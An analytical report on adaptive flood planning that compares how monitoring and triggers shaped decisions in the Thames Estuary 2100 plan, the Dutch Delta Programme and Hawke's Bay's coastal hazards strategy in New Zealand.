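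This disagreement has practical consequences because, until the Agency chooses, it needs rights to the land for every option, in an estuary where demand for land is very high. In December 2025 it published maps of two areas of interest for a new barrier. One covers 4 km² at Long Reach, from Purfleet to the Dartford crossing, and the other covers 7 km² at Gravesend Reach, from the end of Tilbury Docks to the Shorne Marshes. The Agency says it has to secure the land in time for 2050, and it has promised a land plan by 2030. Keeping options open, usually presented as the cheap part of an adaptive plan, here means holding land for several projects when the Agency will build only one.

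### What the monitoring contributed

The Agency moved the date for the upstream walls earlier because of projections. The other main changes came from new estimates of planning time and cost. None of these changes came from a measured indicator crossing a set level.

The Agency reported crossing only one level, the target for the condition of the walls. It gave priority to repairing its own substandard defences and said it would work with other owners on theirs. It also began work on a broader approach to the decline, and it names faster deterioration as one reason for the higher cost of the whole plan, but no deadlines changed. This may be the best example in London of a measurement leading to action, but the action was maintenance, and any competent flood authority inspects and repairs its walls.

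It's harder to say what would have happened without the monitoring. Anyone reviewing an ordinary plan would also have seen the 2018 projections, but the Thames plan required a review, so the Agency had to consider them. The plan's closure limit also let the Agency turn a projection into a date. And because the heights for each phase stay the same, owners who had already raised a wall to the required height had not wasted their money. These benefits come more from the plan's design than from its gauges.

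Monitoring may also be part of the reason the 2070 date did not change. Climate London reports that the sea was rising at the rate the original plan had anticipated, so there was no reason to move the date. The Agency's calculations with the higher projection had also suggested that 2070 would probably hold.

### What has been built

The main programme of works so far is TEAM2100, which the Environment Agency ran with the engineering firm Jacobs and the builders Balfour Beatty from 2015 until March 2025. The Agency values it at over £450 million and says it improved protection for more than 34,000 homes. The team first investigated the condition of the whole system and used the results to decide which defences to refurbish or replace. It planned repairs to cracked brickwork and cavities in four old river walls in Deptford. It also replaced worn tracks in the mechanism that latches the Thames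 Barrier's gates, and realigned a flood wall at Duke Shore Wharf that the river had eroded.

All this was what the 2012 plan called for in its first phase, which runs to 2035 and consists mostly of maintaining and improving existing defences. So the lack of a large programme to raise walls doesn't mean the Agency is behind. But the work so far provides little evidence of whether the plan can deliver the harder works. The Agency describes raising the defences and choosing an end-of-century option as goals for its next major programme, which covers 15 years.

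It hopes that much of the raising will happen as part of riverside development. By 2030, councils are supposed to agree "riverside strategies" with their communities and write them into their local plans. These strategies show how new buildings, parks and paths can incorporate higher defences. A developer rebuilding a stretch of riverside can then raise the wall at the same time, or at least make it easy to raise later. This could save a lot of money, but mainly where somebody wants to redevelop.

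Three older strategies for stretches of the Thames have to be updated and extended to the whole estuary by 2030. This part of the work was at an early stage in 2025. Thames Estuary Partnership's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2025) records that the charity and its partners set up a project board and other groups from July 2024, and that a project manager started in January 2025. By the end of March, the manager had consulted London boroughs about their needs and started to set up steering groups in two of the areas. Community engagement was due to follow in 2026.

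### Money and legal powers

The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* (2023) estimates that the plan will cost £16.2 billion between 2023 and 2100, including a replacement for the barrier. The estimate has risen by about 50% since 2012 because of inflation, faster deterioration and a better understanding of the defences. It averages about £210 million a year, nearly five times what TEAM2100 spent a year. Spending will be uneven because the barrier will account for a large part of it, but the programme completed so far is a poor guide to whether the rest will be funded.

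The Agency says the government's main grant for flood defence won't cover the cost. To receive the grant, it must secure contributions from those who benefit, such as businesses, landowners and infrastructure companies. It promised an investment strategy by 2025 that would propose ways to fill the gap and pay for the barrier.

Legal powers are a related problem, because private owners and other bodies maintain most of the walls. The 1879 Act lets the Agency repair neglected walls at the owner's expense along most of London's riverside. Elsewhere the Agency may repair a defence in very poor condition, but has no duty to do so. Respondents to the consultation asked what powers would compel an owner to carry out an upgrade, and whether it was fair to charge riverside landowners for protecting everyone behind them. Of the 48 who gave a view on the deadlines for raising walls, only 20 supported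 them as drafted and five opposed them outright. At least 31 supported each of the three related proposals, which were mainly about maintenance. The group was small and self-selected, but its doubts were about raising the walls, the part of the plan that depends most on other people's consent and money.

The plan's advisory group, which Julia King chairs and which includes the chief executive of the Port of London Authority, had similar concerns. UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group* reports that the group wrote to Thérèse Coffey, then environment secretary, about the updated plan. It asked the government to give the plan statutory force in land-use planning, find a long-term source of funding, review how to maintain and pay for defences that the Agency doesn't own, and continue supporting councils and the Agency to work with the public. None of the four recommendations was for better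 monitoring. The group evidently thought that the plan's weak points lay between deciding to build defences and completing them.

### A new barrier by 2050?

Reports about the barrier in August 2026, first published in the Financial Times, would undo much of this timetable if they are right. The Greenwich Wire relays that officials told ministers London may need a replacement between 2050 and 2060, which would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build. If it does take 30 years, the decision would have to come between 2020 and 2030, but the plan allows until 2040. At that price, the replacement alone would cost more than the Agency's published estimate for everything in the estuary up to 2100. Earlier public estimates for a replacement were between £6 billion and £9 billion, according to *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* (Rosanes, 2026).

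If the forecast of 50 closures a year by 2035 refers to an average, and not to a single bad year, the barrier would reach its limit 15 years before the upstream walls are due. Rosanes adds that some people inside the Agency doubt whether it can raise those walls, because it would have to involve so many landowners.

The officials' reported reason is that heavier use than expected is wearing the barrier out. A decision on those grounds would be the closest London has come to acting on a measured trigger. But the closures counted up to 2024 don't show the increase, and the plan sets no level of wear at which the Agency must choose a replacement. Caroline Douglass, the Agency's executive director for flood and coastal risk management, said on the record only that the Agency was "actively assessing options", including upgrading or replacing the barrier.

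## What happened to the signals reported by the Dutch Delta Programme?

Since 2017 a group of experts has advised the commissioner who heads the Dutch Delta Programme on whether the climate or the country is changing in ways that the programme's plans don't allow for. The group's main signal was that the sea might rise much faster after 2050. A six-year research programme followed, and in September 2026 the commissioner proposed that the government start preparing new flood works. The signals about drought added to the case for storing more fresh water, but many of the measures already agreed to do so were years late. Nobody was obliged to make a decision in response to a signal, because the programme's pathway maps did not name indicators or the levels at which a decision would be required.

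### A commissioner, a law and a fund

About 26% of the Netherlands is below sea level and about 60% could flood from the sea or the rivers, according to *Keeping track of adaptation in the Dutch Delta* (Ligtvoet, Kunseler and Franken, 2016), a study for the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL. The areas at risk produce about 70% of the country's GDP.

The Dutch government started the Delta Programme in 2010 to protect the country from floods and secure its fresh water until 2100. *Between adaptability and the urge to control* (Restemeyer, van den Brink and Woltjer, 2016) describes its foundations as a Delta Act, a Delta Commissioner and a Delta Fund of €1 billion a year until at least 2028. In this respect the Dutch were well ahead of London, where the advisory group was still asking for statutory force and a long-term source of money after the 2023 update of the Thames plan.

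The commissioner is a public servant who coordinates and proposes, but the minister, provinces, municipalities and regional water boards decide. Each September the commissioner reports on progress and proposes measures for the years ahead, and the cabinet sends the proposal to parliament with its own response. The covering letter for the 2026 programme (Kabinet, 2025) cites the article of the Water Act that provides for this.

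In 2014 the commissioner proposed five main choices, known as delta decisions, on flood protection, fresh water, the layout of towns and land, the Rhine–Meuse delta around Rotterdam, and the IJsselmeer reservoir. The partners in the programme review these decisions and the strategies for each region every six years. They published the results of the first two reviews in the programmes for 2021 and 2027. They can also change a strategy in any year if necessary, but they prefer to wait for the next review.

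The Dutch call their form of pathway planning **adaptive delta management**, which the Delta Programme sums up as "taking the right steps at the right time". *The practice of Adaptive Delta Management in the Netherlands* (de Jong, de Vries and Timmermans, 2021) defines it more exactly as the ability to speed up work, slow it down or change strategy when the actual or expected pace of climate change, or of social and economic change, suggests that this might be necessary. Because the definition includes expected change, planners can act on a projection before any gauge confirms it. The Dutch therefore never committed to waiting for a measured trigger, and their record shouldn't be judged by whether they waited for one.

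Restemeyer and colleagues studied the method's early years, nationally and around Rotterdam. They concluded that policymakers were torn between staying adaptable and an urge to control, and recommended focusing more on monitoring and learning.

### Who should monitor what?

A case study of the IJsselmeer shows how hard it was to turn the plan into indicators. Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017) interviewed six people in early 2014 for *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*. The interviewees came from the national water agency Rijkswaterstaat, the Delta Programme, two regional water authorities, a nature organisation and a farmers' organisation. The researchers also observed expert workshops and discussed their results with government representatives in 2015.

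Under the plan, water managers would keep a reserve of fresh water 20 cm deep across the IJsselmeer and the neighbouring Markermeer. If that proved too little, they could increase the reserve to 40–50 cm, accept some shortages, or send more river water towards the lake when flows are low. The first measures would last until 2100 under some scenarios but only a few decades under others.

The interviewees easily listed the assumptions that the plan depended on. They found it much harder to say what to measure, and at what level to reconsider. The researchers ended up with ten indicators, including these:

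| Indicator | Level the interviewee gave | Interviewee's organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Water supply from the lake | "Frequently" falls short of what the region needs | Regional water authority |
| The 20 cm reserve | "Often" not available | Regional water authority |
| Protected species | No decline | Nature organisation |
| Agreement on how much fresh water users can expect | First round of talks finished within three years | Delta Programme |

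Words like "frequently" and "often" leave most of the decision for later. The level for species is clear, but the nature organisation pointed out that it comes too late to be a useful trigger, because by the time you notice a decline, you have missed the moment to act. No interviewee gave an earlier level that could serve as a signal.

Hermans and colleagues distinguish technical indicators from political ones. A technical indicator shows whether the assumptions behind a measure still hold, for example how dry the climate can become before a 20 cm reserve is too small. Setting its level takes models and specialists. A political indicator concerns how much loss people will accept, which specialists can't decide for them. The first row of the table requires both measuring the supply and getting the region to agree on which needs are legitimate.

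The only precise levels in the study were those that politicians had already agreed, such as the 20 cm, or that interest groups had proposed to advance their cause. The researchers suggest that officials may prefer vague targets because these leave them more freedom to act. The lack of urgency also contributed to the shortage of precise levels.

The researchers found a mismatch between who would monitor and who would decide. National bodies would make most of the large decisions, but farmers, water boards and local managers would have to carry out many of the measures and observe their effects. The researchers propose making sure that the people who collect the data also get something back. The study had only six interviewees and covered one region, and the researchers present it as a test of an approach, but the difficulty it describes recurs through the rest of the Dutch record.

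### The Signal Group

The commissioner's office asked PBL to design a system for monitoring the whole programme. Ligtvoet and colleagues recommended following both developments inside the programme, such as how the authorities were carrying out its measures, and scientific and social changes outside it. They proposed a group to look for relevant outside signals. They also recommended specifying goals for flood risk, fresh water and land use, and agreeing clearly on how monitoring would inform decisions.

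The commissioner created the Signal Group the same year. Its members came from the national weather institute KNMI, PBL, Rijkswaterstaat, Wageningen University & Research and the water research institute Deltares. The national statistics office joined later. The group advises the commissioner, usually in the autumn. The Delta Programme lists advice for every year from 2018 to 2022 and for 2024, and an earlier round took place in 2017.

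The table shows what the group reported. The first five rows come from an external evaluation, *Resultaten externe evaluatie Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma en aanbevelingen voor vervolg* (Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk, 2022), and the last comes from the group's advice (Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma, 2024).

| Year | Climate and water | Society and politics |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | High-end sea-level rise by 2100; more extreme showers | – |
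| 2018 | Faster sea-level rise; extreme river flows; waterlogging; drought; heat | Land use, economic value and population |
| 2019 | Sea-level rise; capacity to drain the IJsselmeer into the sea; river flow; sinking land; heat | Land use and population |
| 2020 | Sea-level rise; drought; heatwaves | Attitudes to climate change; perception of risk; COVID-19 |
| 2021 | Climate change faster than expected; adaptation in cities; less predictable extreme weather | Preparing for rare, severe events; a leading role for adaptation |
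| 2024 | Tipping points in Antarctica and the Atlantic; falling low river flows | Climate-risk information for individual homes |

This is a list of topics that experts thought important, not a set of measurements compared with thresholds. The programme announced eight indicators in 2018, but the evaluators found that the group had not monitored them systematically in a full dashboard. The group had itself noticed that its dashboard was not directly connected to its advice, and that its advice was not directly connected to the six-yearly review. It asked the evaluators to consider both gaps.

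The group also had very little money. An institute could claim only a few days of extra work for each member, up to €10,000, and several interviewees described membership as volunteer work. This seems strange for a programme with a fund of €1 billion a year.

Few people in the programme knew about the group. The evaluators sent a survey to between 3,500 and 4,000 people involved in Dutch water policy, and 152 replied. Two-thirds of them were unfamiliar with the group, and those who didn't reply were probably no better informed. One of the 15 interviewees called the group the best-kept secret in The Hague. People who had read its latest advice were generally satisfied with it.

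All the interviewees thought somebody should look for signals, but they disagreed about how. Six had serious doubts about what the group added, six wanted small improvements, and others wanted a much stronger mandate. The evaluators recommended a scientific sounding board for the commissioner. It would have a wider range of subjects and better support but no dashboard of its own, and someone else would collect the data.

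In March 2024 the commissioner largely followed this advice. The group stayed small and advisory and kept its original task (Deltaprogramma, 2024). It added members from the Social and Cultural Planning Office and the National Institute for Public Health and the Environment. Arthur Petersen, one of the evaluators, had become its chair in January. The group became more professional through the reform but still had no power to require a response.

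### Faster sea-level rise from Antarctica

The group's most prominent signal was that the sea might rise faster than expected after 2050. Much depends on whether the Antarctic ice sheet starts to lose ice more quickly. This signal came from research and projections, because Dutch tide gauges could not have shown it in 2017.

According to Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk, the ministry strongly doubted whether such a weak signal justified studying changes to the delta decisions. Even so, the commissioner and the ministry agreed to set up the Sea Level Rise Knowledge Programme, which the minister launched in 2019. The Delta Programme credits the Signal Group's warning for this research programme. The evaluators are more careful, because some interviewees told them that the programme came from the group, while others said it was already in preparation and the group was one of many influences.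 The signal probably helped, but it's much less clear that the research depended on it.

One interviewee also objected that nobody in the Signal Group was an expert on Antarctica. The research programme was a sensible response, since the ministry was being asked to reconsider very expensive choices on the advice of non-specialists.

The research took six years. In 2025 the ministry had the results turned into adaptation pathways, followed by a report on when the government would have to take particular decisions. The Expertise Netwerk Waterveiligheid (ENW), a network of flood-safety experts, reviewed the decision dates in February 2026 (*Tijdlijnen Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging*) and the research programme's final report in May (*Eindrapport Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging*).

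It took about eight years to get from the first signal to pathways with decision dates, which is a substantial part of the lead time for a large barrier. The delay would matter little if sea level rise stays moderate until late in the century, but it could matter a lot in the case the group warned about.

The Signal Group's 2024 advice still left much uncertainty about future sea level rise. For very high emissions, KNMI's experts gave 2.5 m as a high-end estimate of the rise along the Dutch coast by 2100, compared with 2.2 m from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Both figures are 95th percentiles, so there is a 5% chance of a larger rise. For low emissions, the corresponding figure was 1.6 m by 2150, but the group thought this might be too low because Antarctica could lose ice faster even with little warming. The group had no such calculations for the Dutch coast under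 intermediate emissions scenarios and recommended getting them.

The group added a second possible tipping point, the collapse of the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water to Europe. This would raise the sea further while making the Netherlands colder and drier. The group advised including both tipping points in the next set of scenarios, at lower as well as very high emissions. Seven years after the first warning about sea level, it also called for more intensive, permanent monitoring of signs that a tipping point is near, so it evidently thought the existing monitoring was inadequate.

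The second six-yearly review included proposals for action. On 7 September 2026 the commissioner, Co Verdaas, told the cabinet that preparations must begin now for new works to replace, among others, the Maeslant storm-surge barrier, which protects Rotterdam. The reason is that the climate is changing faster than expected, according to Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026). The preparations would lead to a decision about the mouth of the Rhine and Meuse, where the open connection to the sea could become dangerous as the sea rises and the rivers carry more water. Any change there would have large consequences for the port of Rotterdam.

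Other proposals would keep land and materials available. In its outline of the 2027 programme, Deltaprogramma (2026) proposes reserving space along all the large waters for future dike reinforcement, continuing to add sand to the coast, and ensuring that enough sand remains available.

These proposals fit the signal, but there were other reasons for them too. The storm-surge barriers are due to reach the end of their working lives in the second half of the century, so the government would have had to replace them anyway. Some of the reserved land is for high river flows, which have little to do with Antarctica. The signal probably strengthened the case for starting early, and the research gave planners dates to work with.

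The outline contains no new protection standard to deal with a faster rise. Its goal for floods is basic protection for everyone behind the dikes by 2050. For extreme sea-level rise, the programme's partners concluded that some choices can't be made yet, and they put the subject on an agenda for further development and research. The Antarctic signal has therefore led to a lot of research and, after nine years, a proposal to prepare, but no decision yet to build anything.

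Measured sea level rise along the Dutch coast has visibly accelerated in recent decades, mostly because of climate change, according to the Compendium voor de Leefomgeving's *Zeespiegelstijging langs de Nederlandse kust en mondiaal, 1890-2025* (2026), part of the government's environmental statistics. This makes the general concern about faster sea level rise more credible, but it can't show whether Antarctica will lose ice much faster after 2050.

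### Drought and low rivers

Drought is a better test of monitoring because river flows already show a change. For the 2024 advice, researchers at Deltares analysed flows since 1950 in ten mainly rain-fed rivers in north-west Europe. They combined the data because flows vary so much from year to year that a trend is hard to see in a single river.

The researchers found a strong downward trend in low flows, mostly after 1996. The Rhine's average summer flow had already dropped to around the bottom of the range that a fairly dry scenario gives for 2050, or below it (the advice describes it both ways). The evidence for the Meuse was less clear. Its summer flow was low but within the range, and its driest weeks were slightly less dry than in the scenarios. The researchers found no rising trend in high flows across the ten rivers together.

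This is the nearest the Dutch came to a measured indicator crossing a level, because the Rhine seemed to be about 25 years ahead of a planning scenario. But the programme had not set that level as a trigger. The group advised more research into whether other measures of drought were also changing quickly, whether people taking more water from the rivers explained part of the trend, and whether to revise the scenarios and bring measures forward. These were reasonable questions, since an agreement with the countries upstream might help as much as a larger reservoir if the cause is partly human. But if the programme had set a trigger, somebody would already have had to make a decision, and the group would have been advising on it.

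Two years later, in the second review, the commissioner recommended changing the level of the IJsselmeer in steps so it can supply more water. He pointed out that less and less water reaches the lake in dry periods, when half the country depends on it. Regional water boards would have to alter their intakes, and marinas would need changes so boats could still reach the jetties at low water.

This would take the country further along the IJsselmeer pathway, which included a larger reserve among its later options. It is probably the best Dutch example of a monitored trend pointing to the next measure on a pathway. It's impossible to say how much the trend contributed, because droughts in 2018 and 2022 had already made the problem obvious, and the commissioner made the recommendation just after another exceptional drought, in the summer of 2026. He said that summer had again shown how vulnerable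 the country is. But the review was due in 2026 whatever the weather, and the Signal Group had first reported drought in 2018, so the recommendation was not purely a reaction to individual droughts.

The main problem with fresh water has been carrying out the measures already agreed. Four days before the commissioner's announcement, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026). It found that nearly three-quarters of the measures it examined from the first phase (2015 to 2021) were late. The 15 concerning the main rivers and lakes were three years late on average. Spending on the first phase reached €513 million, 40% over the €365 million budget.

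The decision on IJsselmeer water levels, the basis of the pathway that Hermans and colleagues studied, took effect five years late. The delays also affected monitoring, as a project to measure the flow in the Neder-Rijn and Lek continuously and accurately was four years late. The Court found the delays especially worrying because the minister had regarded these measures as easy to achieve, and many had been planned before the programme adopted them. The second phase, from 2022 to 2026, is also behind schedule.

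The measures that were built seem to have been worthwhile. The authorities set aside €800 million from 2021 to 2027 for works such as water buffers and streams restored to their winding courses. The commissioner's office says the problems in summer 2026 would have been considerably worse without these works. It has an interest in saying so, and the Court's study did not cover that summer, but it's plausible that more stored water helped.

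The Court also found that measures tended to run on schedule when the minister shared the cost and involved regional authorities in time. This suggests that, for fresh water, a more reliable contribution from the ministry would help more than a better indicator.

### Signals about society

The signals about society are harder to trace to any result. The group reported on population and land use in 2018 and 2019, and on attitudes to climate change and risk in 2020. These matter because flood damage depends on who lives behind a dike and what they have built there. But a change in public attitudes isn't tied to a specific measure on a pathway, so no particular authority has to respond.

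The group also lacked people to work on these subjects. The 2016 plan had named the Social and Cultural Planning Office as a possible later member, but the office had not joined when the evaluators reported in 2022. One interviewee said social topics had received little appreciation in the past. The clearest consequence so far is the change to the group itself in 2024.

That year's advice included a more practical social signal. Banks and builders want climate-risk information for each home so that house prices can reflect it. The group concluded that the data are good enough to describe a neighbourhood but not an individual house. It preferred a gradual adjustment in prices because a sudden one would hurt present owners. This is useful advice about a policy that others are considering, but it has little to do with deciding when to take the next step on a flood pathway.

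### Fourteen interviews on how the method works

De Jong and colleagues examined whether Dutch authorities use adaptive delta management as its designers intended. They drew up a list of ten elements from the academic literature, five concerning organisation, such as clear roles, and five concerning tools, such as scenarios, pathways and adaptation thresholds. They then compared this list with policy documents, advisory reports and 14 interviews with people from the Signal Group, the commissioner's staff, research bodies, the regional programmes, water authorities and municipalities.

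The programme's organisation matched the theory well, with clear roles and many people in the sector who knew each other personally. Its tools followed the theory much less closely. The pathway maps showed only the preferred strategy, without alternatives, indicators or points at which to switch. The adaptation thresholds were flexible, and the authorities reviewed their strategies at fixed intervals instead of whenever new information arrived. The researchers say this gives policymakers less guidance about when to change a strategy and what to change it to.

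At the local level, water authorities and municipalities did worse. They hardly ever used scenarios or pathways and had no concrete thresholds. Most used an average figure for sea-level rise, which leaves out the uncertainty the method is supposed to handle. The researchers concluded that the approach was not doing enough to help the country adapt to sea-level rise.

Fourteen interviews spread over so many organisations can't show how common each practice is, especially among municipalities. The researchers also judged practice mainly by how closely it followed the theory, but a departure from theory isn't always a fault. They expect the fixed review schedule to help in practice. That seems right, because a review every six years gives people a date by which they have to look at the evidence, even if nobody has agreed on a trigger.

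The earlier study rated monitoring most favourably, as fully in line with theory at the national level. The external evaluation, published less than a year later, found that nobody in the Signal Group was systematically following the eight announced indicators, which is hard to reconcile with that rating. The two studies may have assessed different things. The Netherlands has plenty of good water measurements, but the group had not connected them to the decisions they were supposed to inform.

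De Jong and colleagues recommended defining policy objectives more precisely, preferably with measurable indicators, because nobody can tell when a measure has stopped meeting an unclear objective. PBL had given similar advice in 2016. After ten years, the Dutch are still working on the first of the six steps for much of the programme. In September 2026 the Court of Audit again asked the minister for more concrete goals on freshwater shortages, and the 2027 programme proposes to set goals for water availability and climate adaptation.

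The researchers also wanted pathways for the four national strategies under consideration for the coast. Two would protect the present coastline, with the river mouths either open or closed. The third would build out into the sea, and the fourth would accept more water and adapt to it. The sea-level research programme produced its pathways four years later, so this part of the criticism may be partly out of date.

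### The change of course in 2026

The second review went well beyond the Maeslant barrier and the IJsselmeer. Its central conclusion is that continuing on the present course is not an option (Deltaprogramma, 2025, a web page that the programme updated with the results in September 2026). The commissioner wants wider rivers at bottlenecks and large new pumps at IJmuiden, and eventually on the Afsluitdijk, the dam between the IJsselmeer and the sea. He also wants people to accept that some land will become salty and that farming will have to change in places.

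Monitoring contributed to the change of course announced in 2026, but the review schedule and the projections probably contributed more. The review takes place every six years and considers new scientific findings and other developments. The commissioner argued that the climate was changing faster and with more severe effects than expected, and that competition for land had increased. He did not base the change on a particular indicator reaching a set level. The change also took several years to develop. In an outline from about 2022, the Deltacommissaris had already warned that the task up to 2100 would be larger than expected, above all for extreme rain and drought.

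As in London, the regular review gave new evidence a way to reach decision-makers, because the cabinet now has to consider proposals that draw on several years of advice and research. But there can be a long gap between a warning and the next review, and the Dutch sea-level research was always meant to feed into the 2026 review.

The proposals will be expensive. Verdaas said spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing has to rise from about 1% of GDP, or just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2% (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*). Even then, he said, the country could not prevent all the damage. The Delta Fund pays for only part of this spending, and it was already under strain. In a February 2026 debate in the lower house of parliament, one member said the fund had too little money for the work it already had to pay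 for (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

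## Have New Zealand councils set triggers and acted on them?

Since 2017 the New Zealand government has advised councils to plan for the coast in pathways, with signals and triggers for moving from one measure to the next. Hawke's Bay, the region that piloted this advice, had numerical thresholds by the end of 2022, but its planners were still working on signals and triggers in August 2023. A year later, four stretches of its coast had reportedly passed their trigger points. In 2026 the Regional Council had yet to adopt the coastal strategy and was asking residents who should pay for it. Storms seem to have prompted more physical work than any indicator has.

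### What the national guidance asks for

*Coastal Hazards and Climate Change* (Bell, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) set out a ten-step cycle for councils. The revised advice for the Ministry for the Environment, *Coastal hazards and climate change guidance* (Lawrence and Bell, 2024), kept the cycle. A council sets the context, assesses the hazards, and finds out what people value and how vulnerable those things are. It then identifies options and pathways, evaluates them, writes a strategy with signals and triggers, carries it out, monitors it and reviews it.

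An important change in 2024 added land movement to the sea-level projections. Where the land is sinking, the sea reaches a given mark on a wall sooner. The satellite record of this movement covers only eight years, so Lawrence and Bell recommend using it alongside other evidence.

They want councils to monitor a mixture of things, because several indicators moving together are more convincing than one. Their examples include these:

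| Kind of change | Example of a signal or trigger |
|---|---|
| Flooding | Number of floods that reach a nuisance level |
| Erosion | Dunes retreat to within a set distance of a house |
| Groundwater | Water stands for longer in low-lying areas |
| Social | Residents start to move away |
| Financial | Maintenance costs more than a set amount a year |
| Cultural | The sea begins to flood burial grounds or other Māori sites |
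| Institutional | Central government stops supporting a road |

Lawrence and Bell leave each council to set its own trigger values. They ask for triggers that are measurable and repeatable at a reasonable cost, leave enough time to act, and will persuade decision-makers. They accept that these aims can conflict, since the earliest signals may be the least convincing.

The examples in the guidance all imply some damage or loss of service before adaptation starts. The guidance says this reflects experience so far, and advises councils to set earlier triggers for roads, pipes and other works with long lead times. According to the guidance, local monitoring probably won't show the long-term trend in sea-level rise clearly above natural variability, so councils should test their pathways against projections. A New Zealand council that follows the guidance closely should therefore expect to revise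 its plans when projections change, as well as when measured triggers are reached.

Lawrence and Bell's advice on making monitoring last is more practical than anything comparable in the London or Dutch plans. They identify staff turnover, competing priorities and unclear responsibilities as the main threats. They suggest assigning the task to a post rather than a person, naming one lead authority, and reporting to the council's risk and audit committee. They also propose legal consequences for failing to act on a trigger, and performance targets for chief executives. A council should review its strategy when it reaches a trigger or after a fixed period, such as ten years. The fixed period is a useful precaution, since it was regular reviews that brought new evidence to decision-makers in London and the Netherlands.

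Residents can help with the monitoring, but they may change their minds about what they will tolerate. Lawrence and Bell imagine a community that decided in 2016 that flooding of its main road more than twice a year would be a trigger. After living with regular floods, residents might want a different trigger. That could be a sensible correction, or they could just be getting used to a road that no longer works.

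### How much of this is law?

Very little of the guidance is binding. Bell and colleagues stated in 2017 that their information had "no official status". The 2024 edition does not change the law either, and Lawrence and Bell tell councils to use whatever processes suit their district.

The guidance has some indirect legal force. As the law stood in February 2024, councils had to give effect to the New Zealand Coastal Policy Statement 2010 in their regional and district plans. The statement requires them to identify areas that coastal hazards could affect over at least 100 years, taking national guidance into account. Lawrence and Bell count their own guidance as part of this national guidance. Councils must also have regard to the 2022 national adaptation plan, which specifies the climate scenarios to use, although they keep their discretion over how to apply it.

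These duties mostly concern mapping the hazard. The policy statement does not specify the thresholds at which a council should change its response, so a council could map its coast without ever setting a trigger. Lawrence and Bell expected their methods to remain relevant under whatever legal framework came next.

A council that does set triggers still has to make them enforceable. Many coastal strategies are informal documents, and Lawrence and Bell warn that these can't affect matters such as what an owner may build unless their contents go into a statutory plan. Statutory plans have to provide enough certainty over a century, so planners usually draw a fixed line or zone on a map, which is awkward to combine with a rule that changes when an indicator reaches a certain level. Lawrence and Bell describe several ways to combine them, all still only suggestions, such as closing a residential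 zone to further growth until a council has dealt with a trigger.

### How Hawke's Bay chose its pathways

Hawke's Bay, on the east coast of the North Island, best shows how far the method has got, because its councils ran the pilot project for the national guidance. According to the OECD, the Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy 2120 covers the most populated part of the coast, including the city of Napier, its port and Hastings' wastewater plant.

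Napier City Council, Hastings District Council and Hawke's Bay Regional Council developed the plan with three Māori organisations through a joint committee. Two panels, one for the north and one for the south, started work on 31 January 2017 with members from the community, Māori groups, business and government.

The panels considered nine stretches of coast, or units, that most urgently needed a response. According to hbcoast.co.nz's *Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy*, they had six possible pathways for each unit, with building and maintenance costs, ranging from little or no intervention to managed retreat. They recommended one for each unit. Traverse Environmental's *Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazard Strategy Adaptation Thresholds Development Report* (2022) gives the pathways as revised in 2021. In the table, "top-ups" means adding sand or gravel to a beach, and groynes are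 barriers built out from the shore to keep the sand or gravel in place.

| Unit | First 20 years | 20 to 50 years | 50 to 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clifton | Status quo | Sea wall | Managed retreat |
| Te Awanga | Top-ups and groynes | Same as before | Same as before |
| Haumoana | Top-ups and groynes | Same as before | Managed retreat |
| Clive and East Clive | Status quo | Top-ups and groynes | Retreat |
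| Ahuriri | Status quo | Sea wall | Same as before |
| Pandora | Status quo | Storm surge barrier | Same as before |
| Westshore | Top-ups | Top-ups and control structures | Same as before |
| Bay View | Status quo or top-ups | Top-ups and control structures | Same as before |
| Whirinaki | Status quo or top-ups | Top-ups and control structures | Sea wall |

Only three of the nine pathways end in retreat, and none reaches it in less than 50 years. That may be right for places with a lot to protect. But Tom FitzGerald, a coastal planning consultant whose 2021 literature review appears in Traverse Environmental's report, noted that people find it hard to plan beyond their own time horizon, which often leads them to prefer hard defences as a first or interim step. National policy generally discourages hard defences, although it accepts that they may be the only practical way to protect important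 infrastructure. Permission for the sea walls could therefore be harder to get than the table suggests.

The councils can change each step or its timing as conditions change. Until someone sets the triggers, the table gives only three broad bands of years for timing. Traverse Environmental similarly argues that the pathways need signals, triggers and thresholds to be "truly adaptive".

### Thresholds with numbers

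Traverse Environmental, a planning consultancy, developed the thresholds through workshops. Community members first described how coastal hazards affected them and what they feared. Council engineers, asset managers and emergency staff then did the same exercise without seeing the community members' answers. The consultants kept a proposed threshold only if coastal hazards would cause it to be crossed and somebody had suitable data or could easily collect it. The community panel reviewed the shortlist twice, and some proposals dropped out because they would work better as triggers.

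The final list has eight thresholds for the whole coast:

| What people want to avoid | Level | Proposed monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding cuts an essential service to most of a community | At least 48 hours, more than once in 5 years | Regional Council with the city or district council |
| Flooding across a community damages several buildings or services | More than once in 5 years | Regional Council |
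| Erosion or flooding kills or seriously injures someone | Any case | Civil Defence |
| Officials declare an emergency because of erosion or flooding | More than once in 10 years | Civil Defence |
| Residents believe they have permanently lost amenity | 50% of the affected community | Regional Council |
| Residents report "property purgatory" | 50% of the community | Regional Council |
| Owners can't insure buildings against coastal hazards | 50% of properties | Regional Council |
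| Flooding closes beaches, reserves or recreational facilities | At least 7 days, more than once in 5 years | City or district council |

"Property purgatory" is the state of owners who have suffered or can foresee damage and don't know whether they will recover their losses.

Most units also have thresholds of their own. One of Haumoana's, for example, is reached if most of the community loses road access for at least 48 hours more than once in five years. At Clifton and Te Awanga, losing the road to erosion is enough by itself, with no minimum duration, presumably because an eroded road, unlike a flooded one, doesn't reopen when the water recedes. Westshore and Ahuriri have only the coast-wide thresholds.

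These thresholds improve on the vague levels that Dutch interviewees gave for the IJsselmeer, such as supplies falling short "frequently". They are numerical, each has a proposed monitor, and they describe harms that residents recognise. They would probably persuade a councillor more than a tide gauge reading would.

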